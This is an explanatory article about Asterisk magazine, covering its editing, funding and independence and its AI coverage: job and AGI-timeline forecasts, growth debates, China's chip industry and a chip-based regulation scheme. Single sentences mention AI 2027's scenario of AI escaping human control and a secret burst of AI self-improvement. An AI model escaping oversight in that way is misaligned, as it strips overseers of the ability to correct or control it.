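# Asterisk magazine and its AI coverage, 2023 to 2025

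## How Asterisk is edited, funded and distributed

Asterisk is a magazine of long essays, interviews, debates and forecasts, with a little fiction. It comes out about four times a year in print and is free online. Clara Collier has edited it since its launch in 2022, with a small staff and an office in Berkeley, California. It covers subjects from pandemics and development economics to the history of universities, and regularly covers artificial intelligence (AI). The magazine grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to find the ways of doing the most good, and that treats the dangers of advanced AI as one of its main concerns. It also has roots in the rationalist community, an overlapping group of writers and readers around blogs such as LessWrong and Astral Codex Ten.

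### Aims

Collier introduced Asterisk in May 2022 on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. She described a quarterly of ideas "from in and around Effective Altruism" that would be useful to committed members but was meant for a wider audience of people who care about improving the world and don't routinely read the Forum. Most pieces would cover the usual EA causes, but she wanted to showcase a way of thinking: finding new ideas, investigating them rigorously, and reasoning openly under uncertainty. In a typical piece, a superforecaster (someone with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions) might explain the reasoning behind a prediction, or a researcher might discuss a problem in their own work. She ruled out pure philosophy, "movement evangelism", and "meta-EA and other inside baseball".

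The magazine's name was meant to suggest risk, the stars and a fondness for footnotes. One commenter pointed out that in sport an asterisk marks a record as doubtful.

### From theme to printed issue

Each issue starts with a theme. *The First Day*, the editorial of the tenth issue, describes the next steps in a parody of Genesis. The editors call for pitches, accept the ones they find "printworthy", send the others a thank-you, settle a line-up and set due dates. Collier chose the articles from the start. When a Forum reader asked about peer review, she answered that Asterisk was a popular magazine and that she would make the selection herself, consulting colleagues and specialists where appropriate. One of her sample questions asked which unfamiliar pathogens might cause a pandemic, and another reader worried that a good answer could help an attacker. Collier replied that she had already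 consulted several people in biosecurity and thought the subject manageable with care.

The AI issue, *03*, gives the fullest view of how Asterisk is edited. The editors began commissioning it in January 2023 and published it around the middle of that year. It mixed essays with a forecast, two interviews, a debate and a short story. The print edition's masthead credits Collier, managing editor Jake Eaton, four copy editors and two fact-checkers, Dale Brauner and Matt Mahoney. That is a lot of checking for a magazine whose publisher reported two employees a year later, and it sets Asterisk apart from the blogs that carry much of the same argument about AI.

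The staff has since changed, and Asterisk's *About* page now lists Angela Chen as managing editor and Nadia Asparouhova as publisher. An advertisement for a managing editor offered the chance to "heavily shape the feel and direction" of the magazine, so a new hire in that role can matter a good deal.

Issue 01 came out on 21 November 2022, and issue 03 took AI as its theme. The EA Forum's *Asterisk* page lists announcement dates for several later issues: 06 in July 2024, 07 (Development) in October 2024, 08 (Communities) in January 2025, 09 (Weird) in April 2025, 12 (Books) in January 2026 and 13 (Science) in March 2026. Issue 10, on origins, came out in mid-2025. Twelve issues followed the first in forty months, or about one every three and a third months, close to the promised quarterly pace. These dates only roughly indicate when a given article appeared, because at some point the editors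 began releasing issues piece by piece.

Only issue 03 had AI as its theme among those just named. Other issues ran individual pieces related to it. Issue 01 had an article by Karson Elmgren on China's semiconductor industry. Issue 08 had Tom Ough's history of the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that did early work on AI risk. Issue 10 had a debate on the speed of AI progress between Ajeya Cotra, known for her forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan.

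### Money and legal status

At first, Asterisk was not a separate legal entity. The Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that runs the EA Forum, acted as its fiscal sponsor, lending it charitable status and handling donations and payroll. Collier announced that the magazine would keep "full editorial oversight". By issue 03, the magazine listed its sponsor as Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity to which the Centre then belonged.

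The money came mainly from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, which has also paid for much of the world's AI safety research. In January 2022, four months before Collier's post, it recommended $730,000 to "incubate and launch" the magazine. Open Philanthropy's *Effective Ventures Foundation USA — Asterisk* (2023) records a second grant of $937,231 in April 2023, and its *Obelus — Asterisk* (2024) records a third of $1,134,769. The three grants total $2,802,000 and came from a programme for building up the community of people who work on global catastrophic risks. This purpose seems somewhat at odds with Collier's ban on evangelism, because she had set out to show readers a way of thinking, while her funder counted the result as community-building.

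The recipient of the third grant was Obelus, a nonprofit formed in 2024 that now publishes the magazine. (An obelus is the dagger sign that marks a second footnote, after the asterisk.) Its first tax return, which Siviq, a site that reproduces nonprofit filings, has put online, is the best available picture of the finances:

| Item, 2024 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Total revenue | $1,267,723 |
| Contributions | $1,241,829 |
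| Sales of printed copies | $12,501 |
| Total spending | $542,823 |
| Payments to writers and illustrators | $110,897 |
| Advertising the magazine | $82,853 |
| Left at year's end, net of debts | $724,900 |

Obelus started that year with nothing, so the return may cover less than twelve months of the magazine's business. Print sales brought in one per cent of revenue, and Obelus spent more than six times that amount on advertising. The public copy of the return omits donors' names, but if Obelus recorded all of Open Philanthropy's 2024 grant in that year, the grant made up about 91 per cent of contributions.

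### How independent is it?

The editors say that they have "full editorial independence" and that they disclose their relationship with funders in any story that may mention them. In 2024, the only voting member of Obelus's board was Collier, who was also chief executive, chief financial officer and secretary. The return reports no independent member and no audit, and says the organisation made its material decisions informally, without consistent minutes. With no vote on the board, donors have no formal way to interfere with an article, but the editor has no other board members to support her if a donor threatens to leave. That threat would be serious because one donor supplies most of the budget.

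The magazine's articles are better evidence than its bylaws. The launch issue carried the journalist Kelsey Piper's review of *What We Owe the Future*, by the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of EA. The book presents longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. In *Announcing the first issue of Asterisk*, Collier (2022) wrote that Piper argues the book "can't quite support the weight of its own premises". The contents page of Asterisk's *01* more bluntly called MacAskill's views "eccentric – even within the movement he founded".

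It was bold to print this in a first issue sponsored by the movement's own Centre, in the same month that FTX, the crypto exchange whose founder had been one of EA's largest donors, went bankrupt. But the complaint in the blurb is that MacAskill has drifted from what most of his own movement thinks, which a loyal reader can enjoy, and some did. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote under the launch post that he "really loved" the piece and asked for it to be posted on the Forum. The review is good evidence that Asterisk will let a contributor criticise a leading figure of EA, but weaker evidence that it would let one criticise its funder.

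Issue 08 looked more closely at the magazine's own community, including in an essay by Sheon Han on the rationalist blogosphere. According to the EA Forum's machine-written summary, the essay warned of insular jargon and intellectual redundancy. Both that essay and Ough's history of the Oxford institute look much like the inside baseball that Collier had ruled out in 2022. A sustained critique of Open Philanthropy's own grant-making would be a harder test, and the contents of issues 01, 03, 08 and 10 include none.

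The AI issue's masthead discloses the Open Philanthropy grant and thanks the staff of Constellation, a Berkeley centre where many AI safety researchers work. Asterisk's stated disclosure policy covers stories that mention a funder, but a contributor can also bring a funder's outlook to a story that doesn't mention it. Cotra, for example, was a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy in 2020 and wrote its 169-page report on when human-level AI would arrive, according to an extract from Astral Codex Ten in Scene Wiki's *Open Phil* entry. Someone reading her half of the 2025 debate would want to know that, but the policy does not clearly require the editors to disclose it.

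The editors have treated reliance on one donor as a problem. In 2025 they sought funding for an AI blogging fellowship on Manifund, a site where donors fund projects in public. In their proposal, they acknowledged that Open Philanthropy was still their main funder and argued for a broader base, "especially for content related to AI", so that neither the magazine nor its fellows would seem too close to any one organisation or perspective. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, offered to cover the whole cost. He was a different donor, but his perspective was not far from Open Philanthropy's.

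Asterisk's description of itself has changed more quickly than its funding. Collier's phrase "ideas from in and around Effective Altruism" was gone by issue 01, which introduced "a magazine about the world and what it takes to make sense of it". In March 2026, the announcement of issue 13 still called it a quarterly journal of clear writing and clear thinking. The current About page calls it "the little magazine of the San Francisco Bay Area", says it wants to put the region's "scenes and subcultures" in conversation, and doesn't mention effective altruism. It lists a grant from Coefficient Giving, donors and subscriptions as sources of funding.

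### Readers and how they arrive

Asterisk's articles are free to read online. A print subscription cost $35 a year in 2023, or $15 for students. Bookshops and newsstands across the United States now stock the print edition. Asterisk publishes shorter pieces on a blog called Dagger.

Early readers came largely through two related institutions. One was Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's widely read blog. Alexander wrote for the first issue and joked in August 2022 that the magazine was "currently headquartered in my spare bedroom". Scene Wiki's *Asterisk* entry, part of an index to his blog, lists eleven posts that mention the magazine between that month and December 2025. When the AI issue came out, Alexander directed his readers to it in his post *"Through A Glass Darkly" In Asterisk Magazine* and described Asterisk as "a rationalist / effective altruist magazine", a label its editors were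 by then avoiding.

The other was the EA Forum, where the editors announce issues and other members link to articles they like. Votes there give some idea of interest. Collier's founding post drew 288 points and the launch of issue 01 drew 275, while the later issue announcements listed on the Forum's page drew between 13 and 40. Some single articles did much better, such as one on insect consciousness (110) and one on the welfare of shrimp (98), but the Cotra–Narayanan debate got 21 points and one comment. Votes don't measure readership, and a debate about AI may find its readers elsewhere. Still, given these totals, the Forum seems unlikely to have been the main source of the magazine's AI readers by 2025.

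Neither the magazine nor its publisher appears to have released circulation or web-traffic figures. The tax return allows a rough estimate of print subscriptions. At the 2023 price, $12,501 would buy about 360 full-price annual subscriptions or 830 student ones. The true count could be higher, since the return may cover only part of a year, or lower, if the price had risen. The paying print audience in 2024 was probably in the hundreds or low thousands, so most readers must read Asterisk's articles online.

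With its blogging fellowship, Asterisk also tried to reach people through writers who would go on publishing under their own names. The editors argued for it by saying that the best conversations about AI happened in offices and co-working spaces and never got written down. They also said that organisations working on AI policy kept asking them to recommend writers, and that they usually had nobody to suggest. The project's funding page set a goal of $70,000, with $40,000 to hire Avital Morris, a researcher and writing teacher, to help run the programme, and $30,000 for stipends.

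Asterisk's *AI Blogging Fellowship* (2025), a call for applications, offered 15 places with $1,000 for each fellow. Fellows would spend about ten hours a week for six weeks from late August writing three posts, with editing, weekly workshops and access to mentors. The mentors were Alexander; Jordan Schneider of the newsletter ChinaTalk; Dean Ball, listed with both his newsletter Hyperdimensional and the White House science office; Timothy Lee of Understanding AI; and Sam Bowman of the AI company Anthropic. The editors asked in particular for detailed accounts of what AI systems can and can't do in real workplaces, and for writers who could explain the various AI camps to one another.

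More than 900 people applied for the Asterisk AI fellowship, about sixty for each place, according to the post titles and extracts collected in Reletter's *Asterisk AI Fellows*. The editors chose fellows from places as far apart as Hawaii and Dubai to write on subjects including law, the military, development economics, China, biosecurity and robotics.

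## Forecasts of AI progress and its economic effects

In the editorial that opens the AI issue, Asterisk's editors wrote that people are poor at predicting technology more than a few years ahead, and that extending current trends is still the most reliable method. Several contributors nevertheless attempted longer-range predictions. The magazine returned to the subject in 2025, and as of December 2026 enough time has passed to check some of its forecasts.

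### Programmers' jobs

In *AI Isn’t Coming for Tech Jobs—Yet* (2023), Jonathan Mann, a practised forecaster, asked whether large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, would put large numbers of software developers out of work. To make the answer checkable, he asked by what percentage US employment in "computer and mathematical occupations" would change between 2023 and 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

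Mann's forecast depends mainly on three estimates. One is adoption, the share of developers who would use LLMs for most of their professional programming by 2025. Mann started from the 1.2 million people who signed up for the trial of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. He guessed that half used it for business and a quarter were American, which came to about 3.5 per cent of developers by mid-2022. He then assumed that adoption would follow an S-curve, as smartphone adoption had, growing slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. This gave an estimate of roughly 10 per cent in 2023 and 55 per cent in 2025, with a range of 35 to 75.

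Integration is how far employers would have changed their plans and staffing in response. Mann assumed that a business needs four years to change its habits, because workers in these occupations stay with an employer for that long on average. Two years is half of that, which gives 50 per cent, but he lowered the figure to 35 per cent because organisations move slowly.

The last estimate is a productivity gain of 25 per cent. GitHub's research had developers coding 55 per cent faster, and Mann reckoned that coding fills about 45 per cent of their time. Four programmers could then do the work of five, which makes each unit of code 20 per cent cheaper. (Multiplying the two percentages is a shortcut. Someone who does 45 per cent of a job 55 per cent faster gets about 19 per cent more done overall.)

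| Term | Derivation | Effect by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth without LLMs | 2.6% a year makes about 5%, less an allowance for interest rates and layoffs | +4% |
| New LLM-based industries | 10% of developer jobs in the long run × 35% integration | +3.5% |
| Extra demand from existing firms | 5% in the long run × 55% adoption × 35% integration | +1% |
| Jobs lost | 15% in the long run × 55% adoption × 35% integration | −3% |

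Mann based his long-run estimate for new industries on machine learning, which had come to account for a tenth of developer roles. He supposed that LLM companies might do the same. For extra demand, he used elasticity, which measures how strongly demand responds to price. He guessed a value of −0.25, so a 20 per cent fall in the cost of code would raise demand for developers by 5 per cent. He based his estimate of job losses on bank tellers. Cash machines could do about 60 per cent of a teller's work, and he expected teller jobs to end up 45 per cent below their peak, a loss of 0.75 per cent of jobs for each 1 per cent of work that could be replaced. At that ratio, if LLMs could replace 20 per cent of a developer's work, 15 per cent of developer jobs would eventually go.

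Mann multiplies the four terms, which gives growth of about 5.45 per cent (1.04 × 1.035 × 1.01 × 0.97 = 1.0545). Adding them gives almost the same result, 5.5 per cent.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) puts the number of these jobs at 5,260,110 in May 2025, up from the bureau's count of 5,177,400 in May 2023. This growth of 1.6 per cent was less than a third of the forecast, a shortfall of about 200,000 jobs.

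Employment grew more slowly than Mann expected it to without AI, so either his baseline was too high or AI eliminated more jobs than it created. The totals aren't enough to tell which. His weakest input is probably the 3.5 per cent for new industries, which is based on a single analogy. Without it, he would have forecast a net job loss from AI and total employment growth of 2 per cent, which is very close to the actual figure, though perhaps by luck.

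The official figures also lag, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics pools six surveys over three years for each estimate. Two of the six used for the 2025 estimate predate Mann's article. In the Bureau's separate survey of households, employment in the same group of occupations fell from 6,502,000 to 6,386,000, apparently between 2024 and 2025.

Still, Mann's title has proved more accurate than his number. Boston University's *Tech Has Never Caused a Job Apocalypse. Don’t Bet on It Now* (2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* column in which Greg Ip reported that software employment was at a record high. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, quoted an essay on New York's rule that companies announcing mass layoffs must state whether AI played a part. In the first full year, more than 160 companies filed notices and none ticked the box for AI. Employers may have reasons not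 to tick it, so this is only weak evidence in favour of Mann's title. Mann suspected that demand for human developers might reach a tipping point by 2030 and start to fall, but he offered no formal model.

### Dates for human-level AI

Forecasts of human-level AI are much harder to grade than employment forecasts, which can be checked against annual figures. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, in the same issue of Asterisk, Scott Alexander tried to grade AI forecasts indirectly by looking at how three forecasting methods had done on smaller questions and how steady their answers were.

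The first method was to ask experts. In 2016 the researcher Katja Grace asked leading AI scientists when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, and 352 scientists answered. When Alexander checked six years later, they had predicted six milestones too early and six too late, and only one result fell outside their 90 per cent confidence range. They had even predicted that AI would write good high-school essays in 2023.

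Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with the same wording and mostly new respondents. This time nine milestones arrived earlier than the experts expected, and none arrived late or on time. The panel predicted that AI would play poker at championship level in 2027, but it had already done so in 2019. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and met five more milestones that the experts had expected to take between four and ten years.

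Alexander suspected that respondents choose a distance rather than a date, saying "six years" to mean that a problem is hard but solvable, whether they are asked in 2016 or in 2022. The median prediction moved three years between the surveys. It would not have moved if the experts had kept to their dates, and would have moved six years if they had always named the same distance. The wording of the question mattered even more. In 2016, the experts gave a median of 2061 for when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2138 for when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. This difference makes it hard to attribute the first panel's success to much more than luck.

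Skilled forecasters might predict AI progress better than AI experts do. On the website Metaculus, thousands of users forecast events, and the site combines their predictions, giving more weight to users with better records. On 56 resolved questions about AI, the combined prediction beat a simple statistical rule by 0.88 points, compared with 1.25 points on questions of all kinds. (Alexander called the improvement on AI questions about half as big, but 0.88 is 70 per cent of 1.25.) The Metaculus forecast for when a fairly general AI would arrive began at 2055, fell to 2033 after the language model GPT-3 appeared, and then moved most of the way back. It dropped sharply again in April 2022, when Google published a model that mostly confirmed what forecasters already believed about the value of more computing power. It hardly changed after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

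The third method was Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, "Bio Anchors". Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AI as capable as a human brain, how fast that power was getting cheaper, and how quickly companies' willingness to pay for it was growing. Her estimates implied that companies would pay for enough of it in 2052. Alexander found her reasoning convincing. He had hoped that an explicit model would keep a forecaster from being swayed by the news, but two years after the report Cotra moved her date to 2040, partly because GPT models had impressed her.

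He found fault with all three but still concluded that transformative AI, able to do anything people can, would most likely arrive 10 to 40 years from 2023. He gave a range because he thought people who hear "we don't know" tend to cheat by taking it to mean "late" if they already leaned that way, or "soon" if they didn't.

In the article after Alexander's in the issue, the historian Michael Gordin warns that even much easier questions can be hard to forecast. In the autumn of 1945 General Leslie Groves, who had run the American atomic bomb project, gave three estimates in three months of how long another country would need to build a bomb. The last was 15 to 20 years for a Soviet project run in complete secrecy. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Groves was wrong even though he knew everything about the technology and had only one serious rival to consider.

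Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, revisited Cotra's model and found that most of it had held up. Computing power had driven progress, as she assumed, and her forecasts of its price and of the growth in spending were close. But she badly underestimated algorithmic progress, the improvement in AI performance achievable with a given amount of computing. She predicted a rise of about 30 per cent a year, and the actual rise was about 200 per cent. Her figure came mainly from a study of image recognition, a task on which researchers had already made most of the easy gains, and she had acknowledged spending less time on this part of the model than on any other.

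Alexander writes that effective computing power was expected to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year but actually grew by a factor of 10.7. Because the error compounds, the expected rate gives a 600-fold increase over five years and the actual rate a 140,000-fold one. A later version of the model, using the corrected numbers, puts human-level AI at 2030.

*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on LessWrong, argues that the hard part was always estimating how much computing power human-level AI needs, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. Alexander answers that her different guesses largely cancel out. Neither side can be certain until someone builds human-level AI. Alexander also judges Cotra's model partly by how well 2030 "matches the current vibes", which is odd because he criticized forecasters in 2023 for following the mood.

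### How fast could the world change?

In *The Great Inflection?* (2023), Matt Clancy, an economist at Open Philanthropy, and Tamay Besiroglu, a research scientist at MIT, debated whether AI that could do most or all human tasks would bring "explosive" growth, meaning at least ten times the past century's rate, or about 20 per cent a year, for a decade or more. Besiroglu gave this a 65 per cent chance and Clancy 10 to 20 per cent. They disagreed mainly about bottlenecks. In the model Clancy described, invention requires many tasks, all of them essential. Machines take over 1 per cent of the tasks each year, which frees people to work on the rest, but each task also gets 1 per cent harder, so growth stays at 2 per cent, much as it did through a century of automation. Growth becomes explosive only if automation speeds up greatly or reaches every task. Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks"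 to prevent that, such as the time crops take to grow, trials for new drugs and licences for many professions. Besiroglu replied that AI differs from earlier machines because one system can take over many tasks at once and people can buy more computing power directly. He also said that the computing power used in training had doubled every six months and so grown 100-million-fold in a decade, but twenty doublings make only about a million-fold increase. Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten, thought the pair should have stressed that growth had been accelerating for most of history until about 1960, so AI might only restore an old trend.

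Two years later Asterisk published a similar argument about AI development itself. *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), by Cotra and Arvind Narayanan, began with Narayanan's claim that the outside world limits how fast AI can improve. He argued that an AI agent that books travel has to meet real failures to learn from them. That experience takes time to build up, and customers may not want to use the agent while it is still learning. Narayanan also found AI tools that write research reports more useful than agents that shop, because the report-writing tools don't take actions in the world where mistakes are costly.

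Cotra asked what would happen if AI could transfer skills from games, code and companies' own internal work, where training is cheap, to other jobs. If ten million rounds of video games meant that an AI needed only 10,000 real examples to become a lawyer, instead of ten million, Narayanan's limit would hardly matter. She thought AI companies were attempting something like this. She also thought that AI mainly lacked the ability to notice its own errors and to learn from little data, and that it might quickly become reliable once it could do both.

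She also feared that companies would use AI mostly to speed up AI research, so that outsiders would see little change for a while and then a great deal at once. Narayanan expected the economy to take decades to make use of what AI can do. They disagreed partly because he was thinking about how long whole industries take to change, while she was thinking about where the first disaster might happen. People who mean harm would not wait for regulators' approval before using AI.

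Narayanan said he would change his mind if an agent could reliably shop or plan a wedding, even if it were too slow and expensive to sell, or if a company developed a real-world AI skill almost entirely in the lab. He said a general personal assistant that worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026 would be "a big shift". Cotra was less specific. She named transfer as the thing to watch, but had found no good way to measure it because outsiders don't know what was in a model's training data. She hoped AI would turn out to need large amounts of data for each job, since harms would then appear first in small forms, but she didn't say what result would persuade her that it does.

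She pressed him hardest on biology, asking whether he would support a pause in AI development if a randomised trial showed that AI could talk high-school students through making a deadly virus. Narayanan preferred tighter controls on materials, but he could accept some version of a pause if the evidence was compelling and openly available models weren't just as capable. Ten months later, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reported a real trial with much milder tasks. It studied 153 novices in a laboratory and found that help from AI made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. This fits Narayanan's doubt that a lack of advice is what holds would-be attackers back. But a trial of that size can miss a modest effect, and the models tested are now well over a year old.

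Cotra and Narayanan agreed most clearly on transparency. Cotra imagined being able to see how AI companies used their own systems, including the results of internal productivity trials, usage logs, and whether AI had begun to lead teams or move large sums of money. Narayanan said that evidence of such wide reliance on AI would substantially change his views. He strongly supported requiring companies to disclose this kind of information, which he considered much less intrusive than restricting open models.

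### Common ground

The same month as that conversation, Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, in which they compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect its effects to spread gradually. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, also came out that month and tells a story in which AI takes over AI research, improves rapidly and escapes human control. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) reviewed Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions with him for Dagger and found him right about chatbots and AI agents, but wrong about a flood of AI propaganda and about how quickly new chip factories would open.

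In July 2025 Kapoor, Larsen and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Carlini brought the two groups together and wrote a first draft based on his conversations with them. The others revised it until they could all sign it. Asterisk published the result, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in November 2025.

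The signatories define "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, just as well but faster and cheaper. They agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that its arrival within the next decade would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor concede little by agreeing to this, because they think strong AGI can't come out of a lab without long feedback from the real world. If it arrived within ten years, their view would be wrong. The AI 2027 authors think it more likely than not that strong AGI will arrive in that time. When the piece appeared, their median dates were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2035 for Lifland and 2033 for Larsen, all later than the ones they held in April. Two of the three are still no later than the earliest date in the range Alexander gave in 2023.

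The two groups agree more substantially on policy. Both say that alignment, or getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend, is unsolved, and that people should treat every system as possibly misaligned. They oppose giving AI autonomous control of critical systems, and they want independent audits of leading developers, better protection for whistleblowers, and governments with enough expertise to follow AI development. Both think a secret burst of AI self-improvement inside a company would be dangerous, although only one group expects anything like it.

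The signatories also agreed that by 2027 or 2028 AI might match or beat human experts on all the main benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. They thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that early that year people would still do most jobs and AI would be unable to make scientific discoveries on its own.

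They warned, though, that high scores might not make AI reliable at ordinary work, and this seems right so far. In a November 2026 test listed in *Our latest work*, the research group Epoch AI gave six AI models real tasks from its own staff's work. None met its standard for an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. The AI 2027 team thinks developers will probably make AI reliable at simple everyday tasks within ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that to take much longer, and expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

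## China, chips and regulation

Asterisk's writers on AI policy often wrote about hardware. Developers train the leading models on thousands of specialised chips that very few companies can make, so whoever controls the supply has some control over AI. The magazine's first article on the subject, Karson Elmgren's "China's Silicon Future", appeared in issue 01, nine days before ChatGPT came out. It covered the history and prospects of China's semiconductor industry. China hoped to compete with the world's leading chipmakers, but Asterisk told readers that China's success was "far from clear".

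American companies design advanced chips, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan with machines it depends on ASML in the Netherlands to supply. In October 2022 the US government restricted China's access to the chips and the tools for making them. According to *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the first controls raised some prices and forced job cuts in China's chip industry, but also prompted an all-out state effort at self-sufficiency. Caixin Global's *China's Chip Strategy for the AI Era* (2025) reports that China now makes half of the chips it uses, up from 13.5 per cent in 2013. That figure covers every kind of chip, though, and China's large AI models still depended heavily on American ones, so the doubts in 2022 about whether China could make its own advanced AI chips still looked reasonable in 2025.

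### How far behind is China?

In *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, an interview from June 2023, Jeffrey Ding said that Americans tend to overestimate Chinese AI. Ding is a political scientist at George Washington University, and his newsletter, ChinAI, translates Chinese writing on the subject. He traced the habit to 2017, when Beijing published a national AI plan and many Western observers assumed China was already a leader. The same thing happened with each new Chinese model. Wu Dao 2.0, for example, had caused a stir a year or so before the interview, but its makers released no paper and gave the public no way to use it, and people soon stopped talking about it.

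Ding and a colleague measured the gap by counting how long Chinese labs took after GPT-3's release to produce models that did as well on standard tests. It took them one and a half to two years. The interviewer asked why labs that could copy so quickly didn't catch up. Ding answered that OpenAI and DeepMind were free to spend money on ideas that might fail, while researchers at Alibaba and Tencent had commercial targets to meet and could justify a big project only after someone else had shown that it worked. The lag therefore measures how fast a lab can follow, and even a fast follower may be unable to make the next advance by itself.

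Ding also doubted that more computing power would be enough. Between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, OpenAI had learned to train its models on people's judgements of their answers, a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Ding's review of 26 Chinese language models from 2020 to 2022 found nothing like it. The principle was public, but he suspected that making it work took practical engineering knowledge that couldn't be learned from the paper.

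The gap has since shrunk a great deal by Ding's own measure. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well in mathematics and coding. The advance behind o1 was a new training method, the kind of thing Ding had expected Chinese labs to find hard to reproduce. As of December 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from Chinese labs such as Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, and trail the leading closed models by months. In EIG's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), a podcast interview, Ding still called China "very much a fast follower". That description has held up better than his figure for the gap, because Chinese labs remain behind.

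His clearest mistake was his 2023 claim that Chinese companies couldn't use open-source methods to spread AI faster. They now lead the world in doing so.

Ding cared less about who invents a technology than about who puts it to use. In the late nineteenth century the United States invented little but was very good at adopting European advances in its industries. The Soviet Union had excellent scientists but struggled to get their work into its economy. China scored very high on measures such as research spending by its top companies, but only middling on how widely businesses adopted new technology. Digital payments had spread quickly there because few people had credit cards, but Ding expected AI to spread more like cloud computing or industrial robots, which need many trained engineers. About 400 American universities had at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference,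 compared with about 100 in China. Free, capable models make adoption easier but don't increase the supply of trained engineers, so the success of Chinese labs since 2023 doesn't settle this part of his argument.

Ding also disputed that China's AI programme was centrally directed. Beijing had just given its science ministry a bigger role in overall policy but taken away its control over major research grants. In April 2023 the government published draft rules requiring training data to be accurate and objective, which some Western commentators thought would cripple Chinese labs. Ding predicted that officials would soften the rules, and they did that July. He also expected censorship to push companies from public chatbots towards business software, but Chinese chatbots went on to attract huge numbers of users.

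Ding had checked about 20 Chinese models, and half came with some discussion of ethics or safety, mostly about bias and toxic content. Zhou Zhihua, who leads a prominent group at Nanjing University, had written that researchers should not even touch strong AI. Ding thought such discussions were real but shallower than in the West. He found more public concern about privacy, partly because of an exposé of the delivery times that algorithms imposed on couriers.

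### Regulating AI through its chips

If a few countries control the chips, they could also use them to regulate AI. Avital Balwit, who worked at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, set out a plan for this in Asterisk's *How We Can Regulate AI* (2023). She argued that software and data are easy to copy and hide, but advanced chips are physical objects that cost $10,000 to $40,000 each, and fewer than two dozen factories can make them. The developer of a leading model needs enough chips to fill a data centre the size of a football field.

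The plan starts with a registry, kept by a government agency or international body, that would record who owns each chip and be updated whenever a chip is sold, damaged or retired. Manufacturers already mark each chip with a number that is hard to remove. The registry would show who had enough chips to train a dangerous model, but not whether they were using them for that or for many small projects.

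Large owners would therefore have to register each big training run in advance. They would tell the regulator what they were building, how the previous version had done in safety tests and which tests they planned for the new one. The regulator could check this declaration without seeing a company's secrets by using a method proposed by Yonadav Shavit, a researcher at Harvard. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of their calculations, and software would remove the sensitive details before the regulator compared the snapshots with the declared plan. If they didn't match, the regulator could fine the company, confiscate its chips or stop the run. Balwit wanted the regulator to act within weeks or months, since a slow case would end long after the model was in use.

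Export controls would keep chips out of countries that didn't enforce the rules, though she hoped other governments would be willing to join if the rules covered only the largest projects.

She acknowledged that nobody had finished the technical work on snapshots, and that the scheme might leak trade secrets or cost too much. The whole system would also be only as good as the safety standards it enforced, which researchers were just starting to develop. In the meantime, governments could require data centres to report very large training runs and check their customers' identities, as banks do.

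A developer might also avoid big data centres by linking many weaker computers. Balwit estimated that training GPT-3 would take 10,000 MacBook Pros working for a month, or 600,000 volunteers' laptops working for one night. The 10,000 laptops would cost $24 million, whereas by 2023 training the model on proper chips cost less than $1 million. Slow connections between the laptops also made the idea unworkable. She thought Chinese labs had the best reason to try something similar, because export controls had cut them off from the newest chips, but they have got within months of the frontier without training on laptops.

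Efficiency gains are probably a bigger threat to the plan than laptops. As developers find ways to get the same ability from fewer chips, a fixed limit on computing power allows more capable models each year. Regulators can lower the limit, but then they have to monitor many more people. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose such a low limit, about eight unmonitored H100 chips per person, in *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*. The registry also does little to control a model once its weights are public, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

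Even so, the basic idea has lasted. The United Nations advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that outsiders can't yet reliably verify a model's properties by examining its inner workings, and names computing power as one of the most promising things to check instead.

### If chips stop improving

In "The Transistor Cliff", which followed Balwit's article in Asterisk's AI issue, Sarah Constantin asked what would happen if hardware stopped improving. For decades chipmakers had shrunk transistors, the tiny switches that do the calculating, to fit ever more of them onto each chip. Constantin gave two reasons to expect this shrinking to end around 2030. If a transistor gets small enough, heat can randomly switch it on and off. Manufacturers also draw circuits with light, which can't draw features much smaller than its wavelength. The price per transistor had already stopped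 falling in 2011.

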